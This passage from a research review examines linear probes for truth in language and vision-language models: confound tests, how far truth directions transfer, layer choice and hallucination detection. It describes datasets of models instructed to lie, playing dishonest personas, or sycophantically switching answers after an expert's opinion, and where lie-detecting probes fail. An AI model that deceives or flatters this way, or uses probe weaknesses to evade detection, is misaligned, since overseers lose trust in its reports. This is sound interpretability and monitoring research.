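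The shared-prompt test sharply lowered several high scores. On Gemma 3 27B, the Zou probe fell from 0.982 to 0.201. A check on Llama showed that out-of-place text alone does not explain the failure. After the persona's prompt, the true answer is out of place because it is not the model's own reply. The researchers also placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false answer is out of place instead. The Cooney probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 after the persona's prompt.

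In these tests, "true" means matching the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant, and the researchers kept only questions where that answer was correct. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied historical personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* and fitted a separate probe to distinguish false claims that people of an era believed from other false claims. This probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to their truth direction. They also acknowledge that a truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

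The new probe keeps the city and translation statements, with and without "not", and adds facts about chemical symbols. The main addition is a set of questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, one prompt tells the model to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" counts as true, even though it goes against the instruction, and "No" counts as false. All three models gave the wrong answer they were told to give more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers.

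These questions make up a third of the training data. In the other two thirds, the prompt asks for a fact, so a true statement complies and a false one does not. A probe that followed compliance instead of truth would therefore be wrong on a third of the training examples, even though truth and compliance remain correlated overall.

Von Klinski and colleagues also measured what each change contributed on Llama. The Marks/Bürger probe's shared-prompt AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.898 when they read it at the marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the statement's last token. Switching to the chat format made little further difference (0.885). Adding the questions with an order to answer wrongly, without the chemical symbols, raised the AUC to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

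The researchers acknowledge that a perfect compliance score is less surprising for a probe trained on data that included conflicts between truth and compliance. But the training conflicts were about saying "Yes" or "No" and the test conflicts were about brackets, so the probe learned something more general than one particular instruction. It was weaker on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3 27B, its shared-prompt AUC was only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and the Cundy probe had a higher average over all personas.

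Passing all three tests does not guarantee that a probe tracks truth in other settings. On Gemma 4 31B, the Cooney probe scored 1.000 on likelihood and persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, yet its AUC with the shared prompt was 0.171. A confound that none of the three tests covers must have reversed its scores.

### Writing the disagreeing cases for a small model

The same method works on Gemma 3 4B with very simple sentences. Each row of this table sets truth against one suspected confound.

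| Suspected confound | True, but the confound suggests false | False, but the confound suggests true |
|---|---|---|
| Key words that belong together | Paris is not in Japan. | Paris is not in France. |
| Correct spelling | Paris is in Frnace. | Paris is in Japan. |
| Obedience | "Yes" to "Is Paris in France?", after an order to answer "No" | "No" to the same question, after the same order |
| Persona belief | "Paris is in France", from a character who thinks it is in Japan | "Paris is in Japan", from the same character |

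A full set also needs the two groups of examples where truth and the confound agree. *Telling FIBS* (2026) has a larger set of this kind. It combines instructions to lie or tell the truth with honest and deceptive answers, in four groups of 1,967 examples each, so the instruction doesn't predict whether the answer is honest. Gemma 3 27B wrote all the answers, but it wrote those that contradict their instruction under a different prompt, and they were inserted afterwards.

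Before using the obedience row, a researcher should check that the 4-billion-parameter model assigns a higher probability to the answer the prompt demands than to the true answer. If it doesn't, the true answer is still the more probable one, so the row separates truth from obedience but not from likelihood.

Likelihood is harder to separate from truth in plain statements. "Venus is the hottest planet" is true, but a model may give a higher probability to "Mercury is the hottest planet", since Mercury is closest to the Sun. If a probe then ranks the Mercury sentence as truer, the probe may be tracking likelihood, or the model may have the fact wrong. A quiz that rewards false answers avoids this problem by using questions the model can answer and changing only the context. For this purpose, the quiz should leave out the line that gives the correct answer.

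## How far a truth direction carries over to other claims

A probe that passes every test for confounds may still work only on the kind of statement it was fitted on. This matters because a truth direction would be most useful for claims that nobody has labelled. A researcher can fit a direction on easy facts and apply it to hard ones if the same direction separates true from false in geography, arithmetic and chemistry, but needs labelled examples of every kind of claim if each kind has its own direction.

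There is evidence for both views. Researchers disagree partly because they have tested different things, such as ready-made statements in one study and the model's own answers in another, and partly because they interpret the angle between two directions differently.

### Transfer and model size

The early evidence for a general truth direction comes largely from Marks and Tegmark. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models (13B and 70B), directions fitted on number comparisons also separated true translations from false ones, with all three fitting methods they tried. Garg's wording classifier failed at the same transfer, so wording is unlikely to explain the result.

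The models also differed on number comparisons. "Sixty-two is larger than fifty-one" is true because the first number is bigger, and "Sixty-two is smaller than fifty-one" is false for the same reason. A model that represents only which number is bigger would therefore separate true from false along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The 13-billion-parameter model's activations showed this pattern, while the 70-billion-parameter model separated true from false along a common direction for both kinds of statement. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface details instead.

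The directions similarly changed across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers the two were at right angles, and finally they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models and early layers represent surface properties, while larger models and later layers represent more abstract ones. In between, a model might represent "close association", as between Beijing and China, which goes with truth in the original statements and with falsehood in the negated ones.

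If so, fitting a probe on statements together with their opposites should cancel the association and leave truth. Adding the opposites did improve transfer. For the city statements, most of the gain was on negated translations, so the probe may only have learned to handle "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though the other test sets do not resemble number comparisons.

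This comparison covers three models from one family, so it can't separate size from what usually comes with it, such as more factual knowledge. Marks and Tegmark also could not explain one exception, in which the difference-of-means direction fitted on city statements and their negations transferred poorly in the largest model.

### Fourteen small models

Vicidomini measured fourteen newer models with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 250 CounterFact pairs for each. These are the results for seven of them:

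| Model | Know-rate | AUC, single axis | AUC, full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

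Probes can clearly separate true claims from false ones in models of this size, even though the models could complete only about a third of the facts. But the test pairs cover the same kinds of fact as the training pairs, so these scores do not measure transfer to new kinds of fact.

Vicidomini interprets the gap as a sign of how many directions encode truth. On this account, the truth signal for a known fact is concentrated along one direction, while for an unknown fact it is weak and spread over many, so the single axis misses more of it. But the full probe is also a weighted sum, so it too uses only one direction. It chooses that direction using the labels, whereas the single axis is the direction along which the pairs differ most. A simpler explanation is that pairs the model doesn't know still differ in other ways, and these differences pull the axis away from truth. A probe fitted with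 labels can learn to ignore them.

The data don't firmly support a link between the gap and knowledge either. Vicidomini reports that within each family the gap shrinks as the know-rate rises. This holds for the Llama models, but the gap grows slightly between the two smallest Qwen models and between two Granite models. Of the two Gemma versions, the one with the lower know-rate has a much smaller gap. Across all fourteen models the correlation between know-rate and gap is only about −0.08, although know-rates are hard to compare between families. With 200 prompts per model, each know-rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the true know-rates of the two Gemma versions may be equal.

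Mixing topics has a much larger effect. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding TruthfulQA to CounterFact widened the gap from 0.062 to 0.203. This can happen, for example, if truth lies along a different coordinate in each of two topics and has a larger effect in the first.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Chemistry | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

The single axis is (1, 0), the direction along which the pairs differ most. It separates true from false geography statements, but all the chemistry statements score zero, so the overall AUC is 0.875. Fitting a probe with labels can give (1, 1), which separates true from false perfectly in both topics.

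To see how the topics relate, Vicidomini fitted a separate axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. If all the axes were close to one general truth direction, they could be oriented so that every pair had a positive cosine. This is impossible if three axes conflict, for example when the first and second have a positive cosine, as do the second and third, but the first and third have a negative one. Reversing any of these axes still leaves at least one negative cosine. With random signs, half of all triples would conflict. The share of triples that conflicted was 1.7% in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, 5.0% in its base version, 13.5% in Llama 3.2 1B and 30.5% in OLMo 2 1B.

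In Gemma 2, the axes for most kinds of fact agree on which direction is "true", but this doesn't show how closely they align. Some of the disagreement in OLMo is probably due to facts the model hasn't learned, since only 13 of its 33 axes reached an AUC of 0.6, compared with 27 in the base Gemma model.

Instruction tuning seems to have changed Gemma 2 more than it changed Qwen. The arrangement of the 33 axes was almost the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B, with a corrected correlation of 0.983. The correlation between the two Gemma 2 versions was 0.882, and the tuned version agreed least with the other models. Vicidomini offers no explanation. The difference is another reason to measure the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B separately.

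### From city facts to three-step arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues tested how well truth directions transfer between different kinds of task, using nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements that take increasingly many steps to check. The first three sets in the table are city sentences from Marks and Tegmark, and Poulis and colleagues created the other six. The last column shows the share of variation between activations that lies along the fitted direction at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, the study's main model.

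| Task | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| City fact | Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Negated city fact | Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two city facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
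| Two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.5% |

The false equations are off by at most ten, so the wrong answers are not obvious. At layer 25, true and false one-operation statements separate well even though truth accounts for only 1% of the variation, so a small share of variation does not by itself mean that truth is unreadable.

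A probe fitted on plain city facts worked well at this layer on negated and joined versions of those facts and on counts over two cities, but much worse on longer counts. Fitting on two-city counts, a harder task, didn't fix this. That probe had an AUC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, while a probe fitted on five-city counts reached 0.82. The two-city probe's improvement over chance was about a fifth of the five-city probe's.

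Even when a probe was fitted and tested on the same task, its AUC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and changed little with four or five. The model can check "exactly 2" for two cities by confirming both facts separately, which is no harder than handling "and", but with three cities it has to count.

Similarly, arithmetic probes fitted on problems with one operation did much worse on problems with two, and worse still on those with three. Probes fitted on two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on three. But the one-operation probe had an average AUC of 0.96 on the first three city tasks. This is good evidence for a direction that works across topics, since equations and city facts have almost no words in common. Adding steps seems to have hurt transfer more than changing the topic did.

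Poulis and colleagues argue that the failures are not simply due to the model being unable to do the tasks, because a probe can read the truth of five-city counts. The probe's AUC of 0.82 does show that the activations contain some of this information. But they did not measure how often the model itself gets such counts right, and if it hasn't worked out a count, there is no clear truth value for a transferred probe to find. The harder statements are also longer, so length may account for part of the decline.

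The study covered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In all four, probes transferred well among the first three city tasks and poorly to the harder ones. Gemma 2 2B has less than a third of the parameters of the smallest LLaMA-2 model, so a direction that works for both affirmative and negated facts does not require a large model. But the first three tasks use the same cities, so they test transfer between sentence forms rather than between topics.

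### The choice of layer

In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for city facts is nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but its predictions reverse on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. High accuracy on city facts is therefore not enough to choose a layer, because the early directions do not measure truth in general. Poulis and colleagues traced the reversal to the general and polarity directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity direction.

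Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12. On this evidence, their two-dimensional account of truth describes one stage in the model's processing, and they would have found something quite different a few layers earlier or later.

Probes could read the truth of counting and arithmetic statements only in later layers than city facts, so no single layer was best for every task. The probes for the simpler city tasks changed direction sharply in the middle of the network and then settled, while those for harder tasks settled less. A researcher who picks the layer with the best score on plain facts may therefore pick one that transfers badly. It is better to pick the layer that scores best on a second kind of statement, though that kind can't then be used for the final test.

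A fixed rule for choosing a layer, such as "two thirds of the way up", is not reliable either. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report that the best depth was about 65% to 70% in five models from three families, but they tested only depths of 60% and above. In Vicidomini's fourteen models, the best layer ranged from just over a third to just under two thirds of the way up, and in both versions of Gemma 2 2B it was the 12th of 26. Armstrong and colleagues also used a different task, scoring answers to multiple-choice questions.

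### Instructions and context

Asking the model to judge a statement changes the direction a probe finds and can make the probe transfer better. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes fitted on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to the simple city tasks when the model just read the statements. When the prompt asked for a judgement, their average AUC was 0.96, and for probes fitted on one-operation arithmetic it rose from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes fitted on the counting tasks.

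The researchers used control prompts to narrow down the cause. When they replaced the question with meaningless words ("Green table running bright.") or a request to read the sentence, the direction still moved, though less, and transfer did not improve. When they kept the question but dropped the final "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. The full effect therefore needs both a request for a judgement and a cue to give it.

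One explanation is that the probe then detects the verdict the model is about to give, and the model represents verdicts about cities and sums in much the same way. This shared representation is probably not tied to a particular answer word, since prompts asking for "TRUE or FALSE" and for "yes" or "no" gave similar directions. A probe that detects the verdict would repeat the model's mistakes, so better transfer would not make it better at catching them.

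According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that adding a premise before a statement can shift the score a probe gives the statement. This is sometimes appropriate, since "Maria has moved to Rome" makes "Maria lives in Rome" more likely to be true. It is a problem if an irrelevant or false premise shifts the score of a fact the model has already learned.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured the angle between truth directions fitted with and without added context, across four models and four datasets. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in middle layers. A direction fitted on sentences without context may therefore still work when context is added if researchers read it at a suitable layer, but they have to check this for each model.

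### The case for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge the idea of a general truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had a model answer questions from seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematical word problems. They then used a second model to mark the answers and fitted probes to predict which ones were correct. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, with similar results for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

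Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better. They also fitted sparse probes, which give most coordinates a weight of zero. For most pairs of datasets, fewer than 15% of the coordinates with nonzero weights overlapped. A probe fitted on six datasets did not work well on the seventh, and no weighted sum of the six separate directions matched the seventh.

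This is strong evidence against a probe that works on every task, but "orthogonal" is too strong a word. A cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is low, but random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine much closer to zero, so two directions with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would still have something in common.

The labels also differ from those in most studies of truth directions, because they mark whether the model's own answer is right rather than whether a statement it reads is true. A probe trained on these labels can succeed by detecting that a question is hard or that the model is unsure. The signs of difficulty or uncertainty may well differ between biology and arithmetic, even if the model has a single direction for the truth of statements it reads.

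Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, studied whether models consistently have truth directions and how far those directions carry over to other claims. According to a summary by Poulis and colleagues, the directions carried over well across simple logical changes to a statement, but less well to question sets such as TriviaQA. Poulis and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the weaker result, but ambiguous questions or the wider range of topics could also explain it.

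In smaller models, Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction for each task as the average difference between correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. The directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA were almost perpendicular in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. In Gemma 2 2B, they were partly aligned.

A low cosine between two truth directions is weak evidence that a direction will not transfer. Averages over 50 examples are noisy, and noise alone pushes cosines towards zero. TruthfulQA is also a poor test of whether the truth direction has changed, because its correct answers can be partly identified from their wording alone. On related subjects, choosing answers with the school-science direction was still 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the models' own probabilities.

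### Why the angle can mislead

Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes can differ completely in the directions with little variation and still give almost the same scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

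Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are $w_A = (1, 5)$ and $w_B = (1, -5)$. Their ordinary cosine is $(1 - 25)/26 = -0.92$, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is $(100 - 0.25)/(100 + 0.25) = 0.995$, because the second coordinate barely affects either probe's scores.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If $w_B$ separates the test statements almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow those of $w_B$ will separate them too. The measure also requires a probe fitted on labelled data from the test domain, so it can't be used to predict how well a direction will do on unlabelled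 claims. The result does show that low ordinary cosines, such as those Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues report, can be compatible with good transfer.

### A spectrum from general to local

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right, because a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, others that work in only one, and many that work in a few. Their main results are for Llama 3.3 70B, and they repeated key experiments on Llama and Qwen models as small as 3 billion parameters.

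They first tested five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe fitted on any one of the five worked well on the other four. Wording may explain part of this transfer. For every kind except ethics, a language model produced the false statements by altering true ones, often by adding "not" or "no", and the probes averaged activations over all the tokens. A probe that detected negation could therefore transfer among these four kinds. Negation is unlikely to explain the transfer to ethics, where the statement to be judged is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

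These probes mostly failed on two further sets, with AUCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model gave one answer to a science question and then switched after a supposed expert favoured another. Ying and colleagues count this as sycophantic lying. But a model might also change its answer because an expert's opinion is evidence, and then a truth probe would be right not to flag a lie. The model did switch more often when it was less confident, but the result held when the researchers kept only confident answers. That makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

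The second set contains true and false statements that follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The labels are reversed, so a true statement counts as a lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUC of 0 on these labels. The ordinary truth probes had an AUC of 0.55, which means they tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectation very well in this context.

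Ying and colleagues fitted probes on facts, definitions, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophancy. The probes carried over less well in chat models than in their base versions. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 3.1 8B and the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the respective chat versions. The Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the probes were fitted with a stronger penalty on large weights. These results fit the idea that later training changes which kinds of claim share a direction.

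### Is a probe that works everywhere a general direction?

Ying and colleagues then fitted one probe on all the domains together, including the two difficult ones, and it did well on every domain. They conclude that a general direction exists even though probes fitted on a single domain fail to find it.

A direction can separate true from false claims in several topics even if those topics have no truth feature in common. In the geography and chemistry example, the direction (1, 1) works for both topics because it is the sum of their local directions. High-dimensional activations leave room for many such sums. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe fitted on all seven of their datasets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes, as did a plain sum of the separate probes. They took this as evidence for separate directions, while Ying and colleagues took a similar success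 as evidence for a general one.

The reversed labels also mean that a direction that fits both the ordinary sets and the set with the dishonest character could represent meeting the user's expectations. The user wants a true statement in the ordinary sets, where they ask for a fact, and a false one from the dishonest character. Most of the probes von Klinski and colleagues tested failed because of the same confound.

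Other experiments by Ying and colleagues give better evidence that domains share some structure. They erased all linear information about truth in one domain, then refitted the probes. Probes for the other domains still worked on their own domains, but some no longer transferred to one another. If every domain had a completely separate direction, erasing one would not have affected transfer between two others. In a model of these results, most of the shared information was in directions common to three to six domains, and little was fully general or specific to one domain. Shared wording could produce some of this overlap.

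After the general and partly shared truth directions were removed, the purely local directions that remained worked on one domain and were near chance on most others. This shows that local cues exist, but a direction that works on only one dataset may equally reflect a special kind of truth or the way that dataset was written.

The clearest way to tell a shared direction from a sum of local ones is to leave an entire kind of claim out of the fitting and then test on it. A shared direction should still work on those claims, while a sum would have no component for them. Azizian and colleagues found that probes fitted on six datasets performed much worse on the seventh. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes fitted on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but that fitting on more than 40 gave robust transfer. Variety seems to help, though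 with 40 datasets, one of them is also more likely to resemble the test set.

The evidence suggests that many simple, stored facts share a truth direction, at least in the middle and later layers, but not that this direction also covers long calculations, the model's own answers and every form of lying. The closest results for Gemma 3 4B come from Gemma 2 2B, and they fit this pattern.

Testing how far a truth direction carries over in the newer model would require several kinds of claim, such as city facts, word meanings, one-step sums and short counts. The researcher would fit a probe on all but one kind, test it on the kind left out, and compare its score with that of a probe fitted on that kind alone. Each kind needs its own score, because an average can hide a failure. For example, AUCs of 0.98 on word meanings and 0.57 on counts average 0.775, even though the probe does little better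 than chance on counts. The worked set isn't enough for this test, because its ten families cover different topics but all consist of stored facts.

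## Claims about images

Gemma 3 4B accepts images, but Lee tested it only on text. Whether a sentence such as "This is a photo of a cat" is true depends on the photo, so each label must apply to a pair of one picture and one sentence. If every sentence appears equally often with both labels, a probe can't predict the label from the wording alone, although cues in the picture can still help it do so.

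### Two captions and two pictures

| | Picture of a cat | Picture of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a photo of a cat." | True | False |
| "This is a photo of a dog." | False | True |

If a researcher used only the first caption, every true example would contain a cat and every false one a dog, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting cats.

Using all four pairs prevents this, just as trading endings does for sentences without pictures. Suppose a probe adds 3 for the cat picture, 1 for the cat caption, and nothing for the other picture or caption. The true pairs score 4 and 0, the false pairs score 3 and 1, and the AUC is 0.5. To do better, a probe has to use the combination of picture and caption.

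The difference of means has the same advantage. Writing the picture first and the caption second, it is

$$\theta = \tfrac12\left[(h_{\text{cat,cat}} + h_{\text{dog,dog}}) - (h_{\text{cat,dog}} + h_{\text{dog,cat}})\right]$$

Effects of the picture alone or the caption alone cancel out. The picture has to come before the caption in the prompt so that the caption's full stop can attend to it. All four pairs belong to one statement family, so they must stay on the same side of a split.

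The design leaves one obvious confound, because in these four pairs a caption is true exactly when it names the object in the picture. Adding the captions "This is not a photo of a cat" and "This is not a photo of a dog" separates the two, since a negated caption is true when the object it names is missing. A probe that detects only whether the caption names the pictured object would have an AUC of 0.5 over the eight pairs.

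### Whether a caption fits its picture

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) reports the closest published result to a truth direction for pictures. The paper studies four vision-language models, each with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a picture, a caption that did or did not match it, and a question about one of the two. Linear probes predicted whether the picture and caption agreed.

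On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, probe accuracy rose through the layers to about 1.0. In earlier layers, probes could already detect what the picture showed and what the caption named, but detecting whether the two matched required later layers, as expected if the models process each first and then compare them.

Hua and colleagues also fitted probes on two thirds of the object classes and tested them on the rest. In the middle layers, the probes did about as well on new classes as on familiar ones, so they had learned more than a list of combinations. They failed on a third test, which paired a familiar class with a new one, and accuracy began at 0% in the early layers. All of these pairs were mismatches, so the probes in those layers must have labelled every one as a match. This test can't show whether a probe ranks matches above mismatches, and an AUC on a balanced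 set would be more informative.

Each false caption named a class chosen uniformly at random from the other classes, so in a collection where one class is common, a caption naming that class is more likely to be true. This probably doesn't explain the high accuracy, because accuracy was also close to 1.0 on two collections with the same number of pictures in each class. Every caption was affirmative, which is a larger limitation because the probes may detect whether a caption matches the picture rather than whether it is true.

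In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B about relations such as left and right. They paired each question with two pictures that showed the same objects in swapped positions, so the model could not infer the answer from the question or from which objects were present. Its average accuracy was only 69.4%.

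They then looked for the attention heads responsible for the correct answers. A head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and Gemma 3 4B has 272 of them in its language layers. They copied the output of one head from a run with one picture into a run with the other. This had almost no effect for heads in the image encoder, but it strongly changed the answer for a few heads in the middle and later language layers.

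For each kind of relation, Stöhr and colleagues picked one head in Gemma and computed a direction $v$, the difference between its average outputs for opposite answers, scaled to length one. With $\mu$ for the head's average output, they replaced each output $h$ with

$$h + 2.75\,[(h - \mu)\cdot v]\,v$$

This steering multiplies the head's deviation from its average along $v$ by 3.75, whether that deviation is positive or negative. Accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on average, and steering randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the gain.

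So information from the picture reaches the language layers in a form that affects Gemma's answers. But $v$ separates "left" from "right", not true from false. An activation that points towards "left" matches the claim "The dot is left of the square" and contradicts "The dot is right of the square". The modest accuracy also suggests that Gemma misreads many such pictures, so a first truth experiment should use objects or colours that the model can reliably name.

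### Objects that are named but not present

Most probing work on vision-language models concerns hallucination, in which a model describes something that the picture does not show. In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) had models describe pictures and recorded the middle-layer activation just before each object word. From one model, MiniGPT-4, they collected 2,716 activations that preceded hallucinated objects and the same number that preceded real ones. They counted an object as hallucinated if a reference description didn't mention it, so some of these objects may have been in the picture.

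The detector was only moderately accurate overall, but it raised few false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 1% of real objects, it caught nearly 20% of hallucinated ones. About 10% of the object words in MiniGPT-4's captions were hallucinated, so out of 1,000 object words, the detector would flag about 20 of the 100 hallucinated ones and 9 of the 900 real ones.

Duan and colleagues describe "truthful directions" shared by different models, but their detector is a three-layer neural network, so it does not identify a direction. It transferred poorly to other models and pictures until the researchers aligned the main directions of variation in the two sets of activations. When a detector fitted on MiniGPT-4 guided LLaVA-1.5's word choices after this alignment, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.6% to 10.3%.

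Word position is a further confound in captions. Hallucinations are more common in long captions, so a detector can score better by learning how far into the caption a word comes. *HaloProbe* (2026) therefore models a word's position and repetition separately from the other features.

Linear probes can also detect which objects a picture contains. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), the accuracy of such probes on image-derived activations fell from 100% to 94.9% in deeper layers, while the model's own answers were 80.8% accurate. The paper attributes the gap to the model's output step. This explanation may be premature, because the probe was fitted to this task with correct labels and the output step was not. Representing that a picture contains a dog is also different from representing a particular claim about the dog as true.

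For Gemma 3, the nearest scores are for the 12-billion-parameter version. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, used 10,000 picture-question pairs from six benchmarks to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether its answer would contain a hallucination. These are the AUCs for Gemma and for the smallest of the eight models:

| Activation | Gemma 3 12B | SmolVLM2 2.2B |
|---|---|---|
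| Average output of the image encoder | 0.674 | 0.724 |
| Last image token, final layer | 0.596 | 0.689 |
| Last token of the question, final layer | 0.935 | 0.901 |

The first row is a baseline for image features, since the encoder never receives the question. The large gain in the last row may come from comparing the question with the picture or from recognising hard questions. Error rates ranged from about 6% in one subject area to 47% in another, so a probe could do fairly well by identifying the subject. On questions about relationships between objects, the average AUC across models was only 0.708. A baseline that used the question alone would help to distinguish the two explanations. As in *TruthPrInt*, the probes were small neural networks, and their labels marked the model's errors rather than the truth of a claim it had read.

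Whether a probe is linear may not matter much. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports only small improvements from replacing a linear layer with a two-layer network in hallucination probes for Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

A model may answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave much the same answer with the picture removed. It compared two wordings of a question about the same picture, one that got a mirage-like answer and one that didn't. Linear probes on the residual stream reached 72.2% accuracy in a model with 2 billion parameters and 61.2% in one with 32 billion. Probes given the difference between the two activations reached 91.8% and 77.4%, but this is an easier task because the picture and most of the question cancel.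 The two-by-two design has a simpler safeguard, since a model that ignores the picture must give the same answer when a caption is paired with either picture, and so gets exactly half of the pairings right.

### Attention heads inherited from a text model

Developers usually build vision-language models by further training a language model on images. If that training preserves how the model represents truth, a truth direction fitted on text might also work on images. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this.

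They gave each model a context, a question and an answer that was either right or hallucinated. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head's output at the last token of the answer, and used the probe's accuracy on held-out examples as the head's Truth Score. They then correlated these scores, head by head, between a language model and its descendants. The two families were Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5-7B with two multimodal versions.

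When both models received material from the same dataset, the correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98, but in two of these three setups the multimodal model received text alone or text with a black image. When the base model received text and its descendants received other material, including real pictures, the correlations in the Vicuna family were 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were 0.04 to 0.08.

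The contrast with Mistral is weaker evidence than it appears, because there is no reason to expect head 5 of a layer in one model to do the same job as head 5 in an independently trained model. The correlation would be near zero even if both models represented truth in the same way. Part of the text data also came from HaluEval, where made-up answers are much longer than accurate ones, so some high Truth Scores may reflect answer length.

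Two models can have the same Truth Scores without sharing a direction. Suppose a head separates true from false along (1, 0) for text and along (0, 1) for pictures. A probe fitted on text and a probe fitted on pictures would each score 100% on their own kind of data, so the Truth Scores would match, but the text probe would perform at chance on pictures.

Choi and colleagues also used the base model's scores to amplify high-scoring heads in models built from it. On yes-no questions about whether an object was present, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +2.2 percentage points. The effect was larger for LLaVA-1.5 when captioning 500 pictures, where the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. This suggests that some of the same heads are useful for both text and pictures, but the method transfers only one score per head.

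### False claims that models accept

Vision-language models often agree with statements that the picture contradicts. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, asked models to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" to statements such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 78% of the false statements and Qwen-VL-chat accepted 75%. When Thube replaced a word like "left" with its opposite, LLaVA changed its answer only 1.2% of the time and Qwen only 3.1%. Labels for a probe must come from the pictures, because labels based on these models' answers would mark most false statements as true.

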